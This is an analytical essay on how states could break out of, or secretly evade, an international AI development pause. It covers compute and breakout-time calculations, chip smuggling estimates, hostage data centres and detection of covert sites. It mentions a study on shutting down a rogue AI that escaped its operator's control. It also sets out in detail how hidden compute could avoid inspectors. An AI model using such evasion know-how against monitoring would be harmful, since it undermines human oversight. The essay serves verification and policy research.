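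This could free a lot of compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute and then shift it away from capabilities research. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on this research and 19% on serving customers, and ends with 19% on research and 51% on customers. If a state then seized all the company's chips, it could put about five times as much compute into capabilities research as the company had been using for it.

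The state next does research, which involves deciding what to train, testing methods on a small scale, and preparing data and practice tasks. Outsiders can interrupt this research by persuading scientists to leave, sabotaging the work, or destroying the chips needed for experiments. The main training run then occupies a large, known site for days or months, which makes it the most obvious target.

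Even so, the sprint may be hard to stop. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied how American authorities could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They concluded that the authorities could not do this quickly and legally, and that on-site backup power had kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A foreign government would not wait for an American court, but it would still have to deal with backup power. Developers also save copies of the weights at intervals during training, so a short interruption loses them little progress.

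Finally, the state has to use the model, perhaps for cyber operations, weapons design or still faster AI research. By then it can keep copies of the weights in many places, so no single strike will destroy them all. But the model needs chips to run, so the other states could still limit how much the state can use it by destroying chips.

### Estimating breakout time

Adding up these steps gives a rough estimate:

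breakout time = preparation + (research time ÷ AI speed-up) + FLOP needed ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Preparation includes expelling the inspectors and seizing and converting the chips. Research time is how long the scientific work, including testing, would take without AI, and the speed-up is how many times faster AI makes it. The last term is the training run. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice.

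The last term is easy to calculate. At 10^15 operations per second each and 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI cap, therefore takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With a million H100s, the same run takes about three days.

| Training compute | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s | 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
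| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |

The right-hand column is optimistic, because it would be hard to link ten million chips for one job and keep them at 40% utilization. Still, a major power might have that many chips. In the *Plan A* scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

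The other terms are guesses. The next table assumes 30 days of preparation, research that would take people a year on their own, and a run of 10^26 FLOP. It also assumes that the others notice nothing during the preparation and then need 60 days to respond effectively, so detection and response take 90 days in total.

| AI speed-up | H100s | Research | Training run | Breakout time | Warning margin |
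|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 365 days | 29 days | 424 days | 334 days |
| None | 1 million | 365 days | 3 days | 398 days | 308 days |
| 4 times | 100,000 | 91 days | 29 days | 150 days | 60 days |
| 4 times | 1 million | 91 days | 3 days | 124 days | 34 days |
| 10 times | 1 million | 37 days | 3 days | 70 days | −20 days |

With a fourfold speed-up, using ten times as many chips for the training run saves 26 days. Raising the speed-up from fourfold to tenfold saves another 54 days. In the last row, the state has the forbidden model 20 days before the others can respond effectively.

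The formula is crude, because research and training overlap in practice and the speed-up would probably grow during the sprint as the AI systems improved. More chips also make research faster, because experiments and the AI systems doing the research both run on chips. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. At that rate, the fivefold gain in compute from converting a company's customer-serving chips would make research about three times faster.

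### Why research may set the pace

A laboratory that has already built the forbidden model, or something very close to it, needs little new research. It can reuse the old code and data, so it mostly needs time for preparation and for running the training computation. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP, a state that deleted it on joining an agreement could rebuild it in a month or two with 100,000 H100s.

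If nobody has achieved a capability before, however, the developers don't know which method will work, and large runs can fail or produce a model that is good at the wrong things. They have to test ideas on a small scale and use the results to decide what to try next. Ten times as many chips let them run ten times as many experiments at once, but they still have to wait for the results of one experiment before using them to design the next. The finished model also has to be tested, unless the government is willing to rely on a system whose behaviour it doesn't understand.

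Readers of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong pressed this point. One noted that if an attempt takes a week to produce a result, more compute won't shorten the wait. Another argued that present models can't pick up deep new skills as they work and have to wait for the next round of training, which is slow. That reader cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI made 90% of the research a hundred times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go only about nine times faster.

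This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme speed-ups, but a breakout could still be fast, since even a ninefold speed-up turns a year of research into about six weeks. The size of the part that can't be accelerated is unknown, and it may shrink if AI systems can replace slow experiments with quick ones.

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. In July, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project still put the median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028 (80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*). The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) moved the forecast earlier. All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Their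 main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. That is a narrow basis for a forecast, but it is relevant to breakout because a state would need only one good laboratory.

The best models for this work may also be unavailable to the public. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they sell. Inspectors who estimated breakout time from released models would therefore overestimate it. They would need access to the internal models, which companies and governments have strong reasons to protect.

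### What the others can do with the time

An open breakout is easy to detect because the state expels the inspectors. Most of the delay is in the response. North Korea tested its first bomb nearly four years after expelling inspectors, and no one stopped it. Having a long time to respond is useless if other governments can't agree on what to do or fear the consequences of acting.

Other states could respond to a breakout by breaking the limits too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines how the technology used to police the chips affects this option. Secure hardware might just let the chips' owners prove what they have computed, or it might block forbidden computations. Blocking stops a state from starting to train as soon as it changes its mind. But it gives a longer lead to a state that has secretly worked out how to get around the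 block, since its rivals must first learn to unlock their own chips. The paper concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, provided that working verification was enough to deal with the risks.

If rivals can check compliance almost in real time, a defector must complete the step that gives it a decisive advantage extremely fast, perhaps in hours. Given the figures above, that is unlikely for a state with months of research left. It is more plausible for one that has already solved the research problems and only needs to start a run on millions of chips.

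The ability to race in response helps against a rival who wants a lead. It helps much less for governments that joined the agreement because they feared losing control of superintelligence, since two sprints are at least as dangerous as one. Those governments need a response that stops the first sprint.

### Models as partly enriched uranium

Low-enriched uranium has already had most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and a permitted AI model can likewise have had most of the training needed for a forbidden one. The share depends on what the agreement permits. Suppose the forbidden model needs 10^26 FLOP and the state can build it by continuing to train a permitted model. If the permitted model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 90% of the computation is done, and 100,000 H100s can finish the rest in three days. If it took 10^24 FLOP, only 1% is done, and starting from it saves less than seven hours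 on the same chips.

By that measure, a low cap keeps a state much further from the forbidden model than the NPT keeps its members from a bomb. But the count leaves out the working code, cleaned data and engineering experience that a developer gains by building smaller models. It also leaves out models from before the agreement. If these remain in use, a state may only need to add more reinforcement learning to reach a forbidden capability, so the weak ceiling on further training in the MIRI draft matters for breakout as well.

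The comparison with uranium is inexact, partly because a permitted model can help develop its successor, whereas a stock of enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster. A state with better permitted models therefore has less work left and does it faster.

Weights can also be copied, unlike Iran's enriched uranium, which inspectors could weigh. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a single drive. A government can destroy its official copies in front of inspectors and keep another hidden. Using the weights does not consume them, so one copy can serve any number of attempts.

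The third difference concerns models whose weights anyone can download. Every state, even one that has never trained a large model, can start from the best of these open-weight models. An agreement can prevent the release of better ones, but it can't take back those already released. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The gap to unreleased models must be larger.

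### Setting limits by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 draws directly on the Iran deal. Under it, an agreement would permit AI capabilities only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from them would still need at least two to three years to reach dangerous ones. It counts two capabilities as dangerous: AI that can improve itself entirely without human help, and AI that can carry out attacks with biological weapons. The proposal rejects fixed caps on capability, chips or training compute as the basis for a pause.

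Negotiators could reach the target by allowing either a strong model and few chips or a weaker model and more chips. In the proposal's rough example, permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given limit on chips might yield the same breakout time as permitting Anthropic's older Fable 5.0 with twice as many chips. If a better algorithm leaked, the authority in charge could tighten either limit. The author's instinct is that governments should destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

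This gets the purpose of a limit right. A harmless model can still leave a state too close to having a dangerous one, and a cap based only on present harm would not account for that. The proposal also makes the tradeoff between limiting models and limiting chips explicit, which helps negotiators who can get more of one than of the other.

The quantity to be limited is hard to measure. Even for Iran, where analysts knew how much uranium a bomb needs and had inspectors' reports, estimates could differ by a factor of two. For AI, nobody knows how much research or compute separates a given model from full self-improvement. The author allows for this uncertainty by setting the target at three years in the hope that the true figure is at least one. This threefold margin for error seems small given how much the AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts within a few months.

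The proposal's own figures also show that deleting models could achieve little. Its author thinks that full self-improvement is one to two years away at the current rate of progress, and that open models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. If every copy of every closed model were deleted, a team starting from the best open model would then need 18 to 32 months to get there. With Raschka's figure of three months for the gap, the range is 15 to 27 months, or somewhat more if the author was counting from the unreleased models. So even perfect deletion, which is impossible to verify, might not keep such a team two years away from full self-improvement.

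The rest would have to come from limiting chips. If the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb also holds in reverse, stretching 15 months to three years would mean cutting the compute available for research by about 70%. Rules about how companies use their chips wouldn't count towards this cut, because a state in breakout would ignore them from the first day. The limits would have to reduce the number of chips that exist or that the state can get hold of.

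The choice of two to three years also rests on an assumption about politics. The author wants at least one real year because institutions are slow, noting that many organizations hold their top-level meetings once a year, but concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary. The Iran deal also used a one-year standard, but that margin was never tested because Iran did not attempt an open breakout while the limits were in force.

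### Davidson's "dry tinder"

*Plan A* instead lets the number of chips grow enormously. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry tinder. If the rules collapse, a state can use all the permitted compute for forbidden research.

Davidson calculates how much faster an intelligence explosion would then be. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and roughly another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion five times faster, a collapse of the deal in 2033 would make it 25 times faster, and a collapse in 2040 about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

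The 2040 figure is hard to believe. It extends a rule of thumb over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute and leaves almost no room for steps that take a fixed amount of time. If a year's research included one unavoidable week-long experiment, the speed-up could never exceed 52-fold. This objection applies less to the 2033 figure, and Kokotajlo tells 80,000 Hours that a one-year path to superintelligence might shrink to about a month by then, which would still leave governments very little time to respond.

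Published algorithms would add to the breakout risk from compute. Under *Plan A*, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A defector could therefore apply the banned methods almost at once, which would shorten the research term in the breakout formula. The plan also lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so the number able to sprint would grow. Davidson expects this to make the pause unstable, because a government that fears a rival's sprint has a reason to start its own first.

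How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI development would be without the deal. Davidson grants that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster does little extra harm. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the deal could create a new danger.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals who can pause AI development, pay to monitor each other, and cheat. Their agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs neither side more than it gains from cooperating. Growing compute shortens the time available for a response, so the agreement eventually fails. In the paper's main example, it lasts 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends that to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These durations depend on the numbers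 chosen for the example, but the mechanism applies to any pause that lets compute grow.

### Chips as hostages

*Plan A* addresses this problem, which Davidson had raised when commenting on a draft. It proposes what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival to keep running. If either side broke the deal, the other could stop the messages, seize the buildings or destroy them.

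Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the plan uses both methods because hackers might defeat a lock on a chip, whereas putting data centres abroad is a crude but dependable safeguard. He argued that destroying a data centre in Mongolia would also be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at one outside Washington. He does not insist on particular host countries, and expects that some would welcome the investment and influence.

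The arrangement covers only data centres built after the deal. If it works, a breakout leaves both sides with roughly the compute they had before the deal. The sprint would then take about the original year, and probably less, because algorithms published in the meantime would still be available.

Davidson doubts that it would work. Detection might take several days and come too late, and a defector might copy its weights and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres. It might also disable the locks in secret beforehand, or fly in troops to defend the buildings. Deciding where to put the data centres is harder with more than two powers. If some European data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States would depend on China to help stop a European breakout, and China and Europe could break out together.

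Davidson's main worry is that the victim would choose not to retaliate. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could also deter the victim from punishing a breakout. If the United States defected and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. It might also be worse placed in the race that followed. Each side would keep a protected reserve of chips matching its share before the deal, so by his figures the American advantage in compute would grow from about 2:1 to 10:1. To stop the defector from rebuilding quickly, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which might make up most of the economy by the late 2030s.

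Kokotajlo replies that the cost should be enormous. If governments could destroy a rival's data centres at little cost, they would be tempted to do it in a trade dispute. If the cost were very high, they would do it only to stop something they feared even more, such as a rival about to gain complete dominance, and would use tariffs and diplomacy in milder cases. Under the plan, logs of research activity would also be published in real time, so that rival companies and governments could spot a dangerous project without waiting for a monthly inspection.

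Kokotajlo concedes that governments might hesitate. In one of his scenarios, a new American president believes the alignment problem is nearly solved and lets companies begin the forbidden research. Other countries are worried, but not enough to wreck their economies, so the sprint goes ahead. He still thinks this would be better than no deal, because researchers would have had several more years to work on safety.

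That may be true, but it means the hostages would fail just when leaders disagree about the risk. Iran's case gives some support to Davidson's doubts, since the European governments took years to use "snapback", although it would have harmed them far less than losing their data centres. Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. The arrangement would also contradict the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

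The alternative is to pause hardware growth and let algorithms improve slowly. Davidson leans towards starting this way, because governments can add data centres later but would be very reluctant to tear down ones they had built. Kokotajlo calls the idea a reasonable variant. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published a day after *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) suggested working out a version that limits compute instead of algorithms, and thought it might be easier to enforce.

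Kokotajlo prefers growth in compute to progress in algorithms because he thinks it is safer, partly since governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also expects new methods to bring more unpleasant surprises than larger versions of familiar ones. With plentiful compute, he points out, developers could use safer but less efficient designs, even ones that need ten times as much compute.

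The pause on hardware is clearly stronger against an open breakout. A state that withdraws from the agreement can start building chip factories and data centres the same day, but construction will take a long time and be visible to everyone. The pause is weaker against secret programmes, which can steal a better algorithm much more easily than a data centre.

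## Sneak-out: how much computing power could be hidden

A state that sneaks out can do forbidden work only on chips that inspectors don't know about and on declared chips where it can hide that work, whereas a state that breaks out can use every chip on its territory. The size of the hidden stock largely determines what a state can train in secret and how soon.

### Where hidden chips could come from

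A state could set chips aside before the agreement begins, divert them later from declared stocks or deliveries, or make them in secret. At any moment,

hidden compute = set aside + diverted + secretly made − found by inspectors − broken.

Chips set aside before the agreement takes effect are usually the biggest problem. Until then, nobody has to register chips, and ownership records are scattered among manufacturers, dealers and cloud companies. Inspectors taking the first inventory have to piece together where those chips went. Afterwards, they can track each new chip from the factory, so a missing one leaves a gap in an existing record.

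A small error in the first inventory could hide as many chips as a state could divert from new production over many years. If inspectors miss 1% of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the *Plan A* scenario, two million are hidden from the first day. If the agreement then limits production to 10 million replacement chips a year, a state that diverts 1% of them would need 20 years to collect another two million.

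*Plan A* doesn't hold production down, so the amount a state could hide would grow. The hundredfold growth that Forethought cites for 2030 to 2033 would bring the total to at least 20 billion H100-equivalents. If one in ten thousand of the new ones were diverted, the cheating state would gain two million within three years. Under an agreement that allows such fast growth, inspectors have to track deliveries even more closely than they counted the original stock, although two million would by then be a far smaller share of the total.

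States would also know about the first inventory in advance. News of American plans to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, leaked nearly six months before the rule appeared in December 2024. According to *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress in Washington, the Chinese company Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Negotiations over an AI treaty would probably take longer than six months, and much of the world would be following them.

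Huawei had also used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a processor's circuits, in violation of the controls. Its 910C processor combines two dies, so these would be enough for up to a million processors. Inspectors who counted only finished chips would miss both stockpiles.

Making chips in secret is much harder. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of *Plan A*, points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, among them TSMC's in Taiwan, Intel's in the United States and SMIC's in China. He calls new chips easy to control because the two governments can order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check. A secret factory would need machines that only one company, based in the Netherlands, makes. As of 2025, Chinese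 chips also played a small part in China's own AI development. Chinese developers had trained only two of 22 notable models on them, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank CNAS.

"Easy" is an overstatement, because Huawei's two million dies came from TSMC, the most important of these factories. Concentrated manufacturing helps only if someone at the factory knows who the customer really is. The US government has since introduced a rule requiring chip factories to check their customers more carefully.

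### How many chips smugglers took to China

The best evidence on large numbers of undeclared chips comes from evasion of American export controls, which have covered advanced AI chips since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI compute at the time and 3% of the world's.

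Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways, because smugglers must first get chips out of the legal supply chain and then get them to a user in China.

| Line of evidence | Starting point | Main correction | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains | Cases that nobody has detected | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
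| Resale | Number of sellers in China × chips per seller | Chips that bypass these sellers | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | Average of both, with more weight on diversion | | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The diversion estimate starts from twelve alleged cases, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them make up nine tenths of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

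To estimate total smuggling from known cases, the researchers had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Their median is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Their range is 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The estimated total depends heavily on this rate. If 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversion were real, a detection rate of 25% would imply 600,000 in total, 10% would imply 1.5 million, and 80% would imply fewer than 190,000.

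The resale estimate doesn't depend on that guess, but it depends on others. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found dozens of sellers in 2024, some with a few dozen chips and others with orders for thousands. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, each generally selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips per year. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. Because the number of sellers and the number of chips per seller are both uncertain, multiplying them gives a very wide range with a long upper tail.

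The combined interval is probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces the spread if their errors are independent, but these two draw on some of the same press reports. Outside estimates also add less support than they seem to. Researchers at CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS one, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. The lower end is more solid, because the publicly alleged cases alone would reach it if most of them are true.

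### What smuggling shows about evading a treaty

Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips across borders despite restrictions imposed by the country that designs them, and they had not stopped by autumn 2026. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach Chinese users. It draws on Chinese government records, trade data and company registers, which inspectors could also use.

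But smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden, and a sneak-out requires chips that stay hidden for as long as the programme lasts. China doesn't forbid the sale of chips that the United States restricts, so a buyer can install them in an ordinary data centre and use them for years. Under a treaty, inspectors would visit such data centres and find many of the 660,000 in the first inventory, especially if the agreement promised not to punish owners for how they got the chips.

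American enforcement was also weak. CNAS notes that China's long record of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. If both governments believed their survival depended on a treaty, they would presumably enforce it with more inspectors and heavier penalties.

However, a government would be better at cheating than these smugglers. Reporters could find grey-market sellers because those sellers have to find customers. Epoch AI points out that a scheme that stays inside one organisation is much harder to see. The 25% detection rate may therefore be too high for a secret state programme. The rate also includes schemes discovered long after the chips had arrived, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. Late detection helps inspectors look for the chips, but a year's delay could give the state enough time to train a model.

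Epoch AI's figures also leave out chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent over the internet, a practice American rules generally allow. A treaty would need to include monitoring of what foreign customers do on declared chips, because an inventory of the chips would not reveal misuse.

### The estimate behind Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a supplement on covert projects together with *Plan A*. It assumes that China competently diverts chips starting one year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. The group estimates that China would then hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) at the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

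With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The reported median of 1.5 million is 0.75% of the total and falls within that interval. It does not yet allow for detection once the project is running, when its power use, heat, staff and data could reveal it. "Unambiguous" is also a demanding standard. American intelligence might well strongly suspect a project without having unambiguous evidence of it, and the government would then have to decide whether to act on that suspicion.

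*Introducing Plan A* uses the better-known figure of 98.5% for two very different claims. It first presents the figure as the share of all existing chips that the two governments could trace, and then says that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of *China's* chips under audit. By Epoch AI's figures, China had roughly 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share still held in 2029, China would own 18 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of those would be 270,000. The median of 1.5 million would be about 8% of China's compute. So the supplement's numbers don't support the second, stronger claim unless China's share of the world's compute rises enormously.

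Rodriguez and Cox give a third figure in their summary of the interview with Kokotajlo: about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that states could declare. This figure describes where chips are now, not how many a determined government could remove before the inspectors arrive.

Smuggling offers a rough check on the *Plan A* range. The 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 were about 3% of world compute, more than twice the upper end of the range. Some of the difference is to be expected, because inspectors could easily find many of those chips. But the comparison also shows that the range depends heavily on the assumption that the United States does its part well.

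The group considers the estimate tentative. Larsen writes that many members had different intuitions about covert projects during the writing and that they remain substantially uncertain. He wants to know whether governments or private actors could do anything soon to make such projects far less viable.

### What a hidden stock could train

The training-time formula used for breakout also applies here. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

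| Hidden H100s | Share of 200 million | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 6 days | 2 months | 19 months |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 2 days | 19 days | 6 months |

A stock of 10,000 is tiny compared with any of the estimates above. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is 66 times as large. Yet such a stock would exceed the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP within three days.

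The table overstates what a hidden programme could do. Its figures apply only if all the chips work on a single run, which requires fast links between them and is harder to keep secret as the stock grows. They also leave out the computing time needed for experiments. If a programme spent half its computing time on research, the run in the first row would take 580 days instead of 290.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about ten notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. A state with 10,000 hidden H100s would need most of a year for a training run of that size, and would only be catching up with models that others had already built.

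### Passing a danger level and keeping pace

Whether this matters depends on what a hidden programme would have to achieve to be a threat. It might only need to reach a fixed danger level, such as AI that can help design a biological weapon or improve itself without human help, or it might need to keep pace with the declared programmes. A programme can easily reach the danger level and still fall behind the declared ones.

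A hidden stock of chips mostly needs time to pass a fixed capability level. In a year, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose reaching the danger level takes 10^28 FLOP with today's algorithms, about 80 times as much. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a one-year run on those chips will be enough after four years. If research restrictions slow the improvement to 1.3-fold a year, the wait is about 17 years. Research restrictions can therefore cause a long delay even if inspectors never find the chips, but only if the hidden programme can't make the same improvements itself.

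It is much harder for a hidden programme to keep pace if the declared programmes continue to grow. A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is 0.75% of the world's compute in 2029, but less than 0.01% after the hundredfold growth in *Plan A*.

The AI Futures Project concludes that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. Critics found this odd because the leading companies in the same scenario are only about a year away from superintelligence when the pause begins. The covert project takes longer because it is short of compute, with only about 500,000 H100-equivalents in the branch of the scenario that follows one. Larsen gives the group's rule of thumb that with ten times less compute, an intelligence explosion takes about six times as long, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

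Suppose the leading company has 20 million, a tenth of the world's total. The next table extends the rule somewhat beyond the tenfold cut the group worked it out for.

| Hidden stock | Compute compared with the leader | Time for one year of the leader's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 40 times less | 18 years (7–28) |
| 1.5 million | 13 times less | 7–8 years (4–10) |
| 2.8 million | 7 times less | 4–5 years (3–6) |

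The decade thus depends on the hidden stock being well below the group's own median. With the median stock, the hidden project could reach superintelligence before the declared programmes do in 2040, which would be a serious problem for *Plan A*. *Introducing Plan A* gives the hidden project as one of the main reasons for the two governments to finish what they want to do within about ten years. The shorter times matter less if detection during those years is as good as the group hopes, but the plan then depends on finding the project rather than on the project being slow.

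A government that fears a rival's dominance should care most about whether a hidden programme can keep pace with the leaders, because a hidden system is of limited military use if everyone else has better ones to defend themselves with. But if it fears that someone will lose control of a superintelligence, or build a weapon against which there is no good defence, a programme that arrives years behind the leaders is still a danger. Rodriguez and Cox write in their summary that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. That should reassure a government worried about dominance, but not one worried about these other dangers.

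Under a strict cap, the two questions become one. Declared programmes stay at 10^24 FLOP, so a hidden one overtakes them almost at once and keeps its lead for as long as it stays hidden. Defenders of *Plan A* use this to argue against an indefinite halt. They say 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage in a world full of advanced AI, but might give it a lot in 2040 if everyone else had stopped in 2030. This is a fair point, although a strict cap also denies the hidden programme a stream of better declared models and methods to copy.

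One critic doubts that scarce compute would hold back a covert project at all. On a common but very uncertain estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly what one H100 does at full speed. On that estimate, 1.5 million H100s could run more than a million minds if someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain. Nobody has, but such a discovery would make all the times in the table worthless. The proposed answer is to restrict algorithms too, but the critic asks what would stop a secret project from discovering the forbidden ones itself. The only obstacle would be its limited capacity for experiments, and the project would at least know that nobody else was allowed to use those algorithms.

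Copying is the more immediate difficulty. Larsen lists two open problems: whether governments can tell early if the theft of model weights is preventable, and how to limit what a project gains from distilling stronger models. *Plan A* assumes that governments can eventually agree on whether theft is preventable. A project that stole the best declared model would catch up with the leaders in a day, whatever the size of its hidden stock of chips, and would need chips only to run and improve the model.

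## Sneak-out: what a secret programme would reveal

Hidden chips need a building, electricity, cooling, money and people, and any of these could reveal a secret programme. An H100 draws 0.7 kW on its own and about 1.4 kW with its share of servers, network and cooling. A site with 10,000 of them needs about 14 MW. The 1.5 million in the AI Futures Project's median estimate would need 2.1 GW, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

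The next table compares a large and a small hidden site, using the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip.

| Sign | Who can observe it | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | Innocent lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | Any state with good satellites | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | A few air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| Electricity use | The utility, and anyone it shows its records to | 140 MW | 1.4 MW | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
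| Construction | Satellites, neighbours, building firms | A major building site | Perhaps only a refitted hall | Factories, ordinary data centres |
| Purchases | Chip makers, dealers, banks | $3.1 billion for chips | $31 million for chips | Cloud companies, universities |
| Staff | Colleagues, families, foreign intelligence | Engineers, technicians, guards | A small team | Permitted AI work |

### Power and heat

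Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outside or on the roof. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how this equipment becomes less conspicuous as sites get smaller. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hotel, and one with 100 needs little more than ordinary air conditioning.

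Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW, or about 7,000 H100s at 1.4 kW each. Their evidence is one open-source project, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. The test also assumed that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that actively concealed a site might be able to hide even 100,000 H100s, though it would be difficult.

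Finding a data centre in a large country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI compute. A 100 MW site could hold 70,000 H100s. Even when researchers understand a building perfectly, they may not know who is using it.

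Electricity records would help, because a data centre draws much the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings don't. But many legitimate sites also use power this way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low, and many other businesses run around the clock. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. A bigger difficulty in a sneak-out is that the utility answers to the government that is cheating. Foreign states can use satellites without that government's permission, but to see the records they would need its cooperation or a spy.

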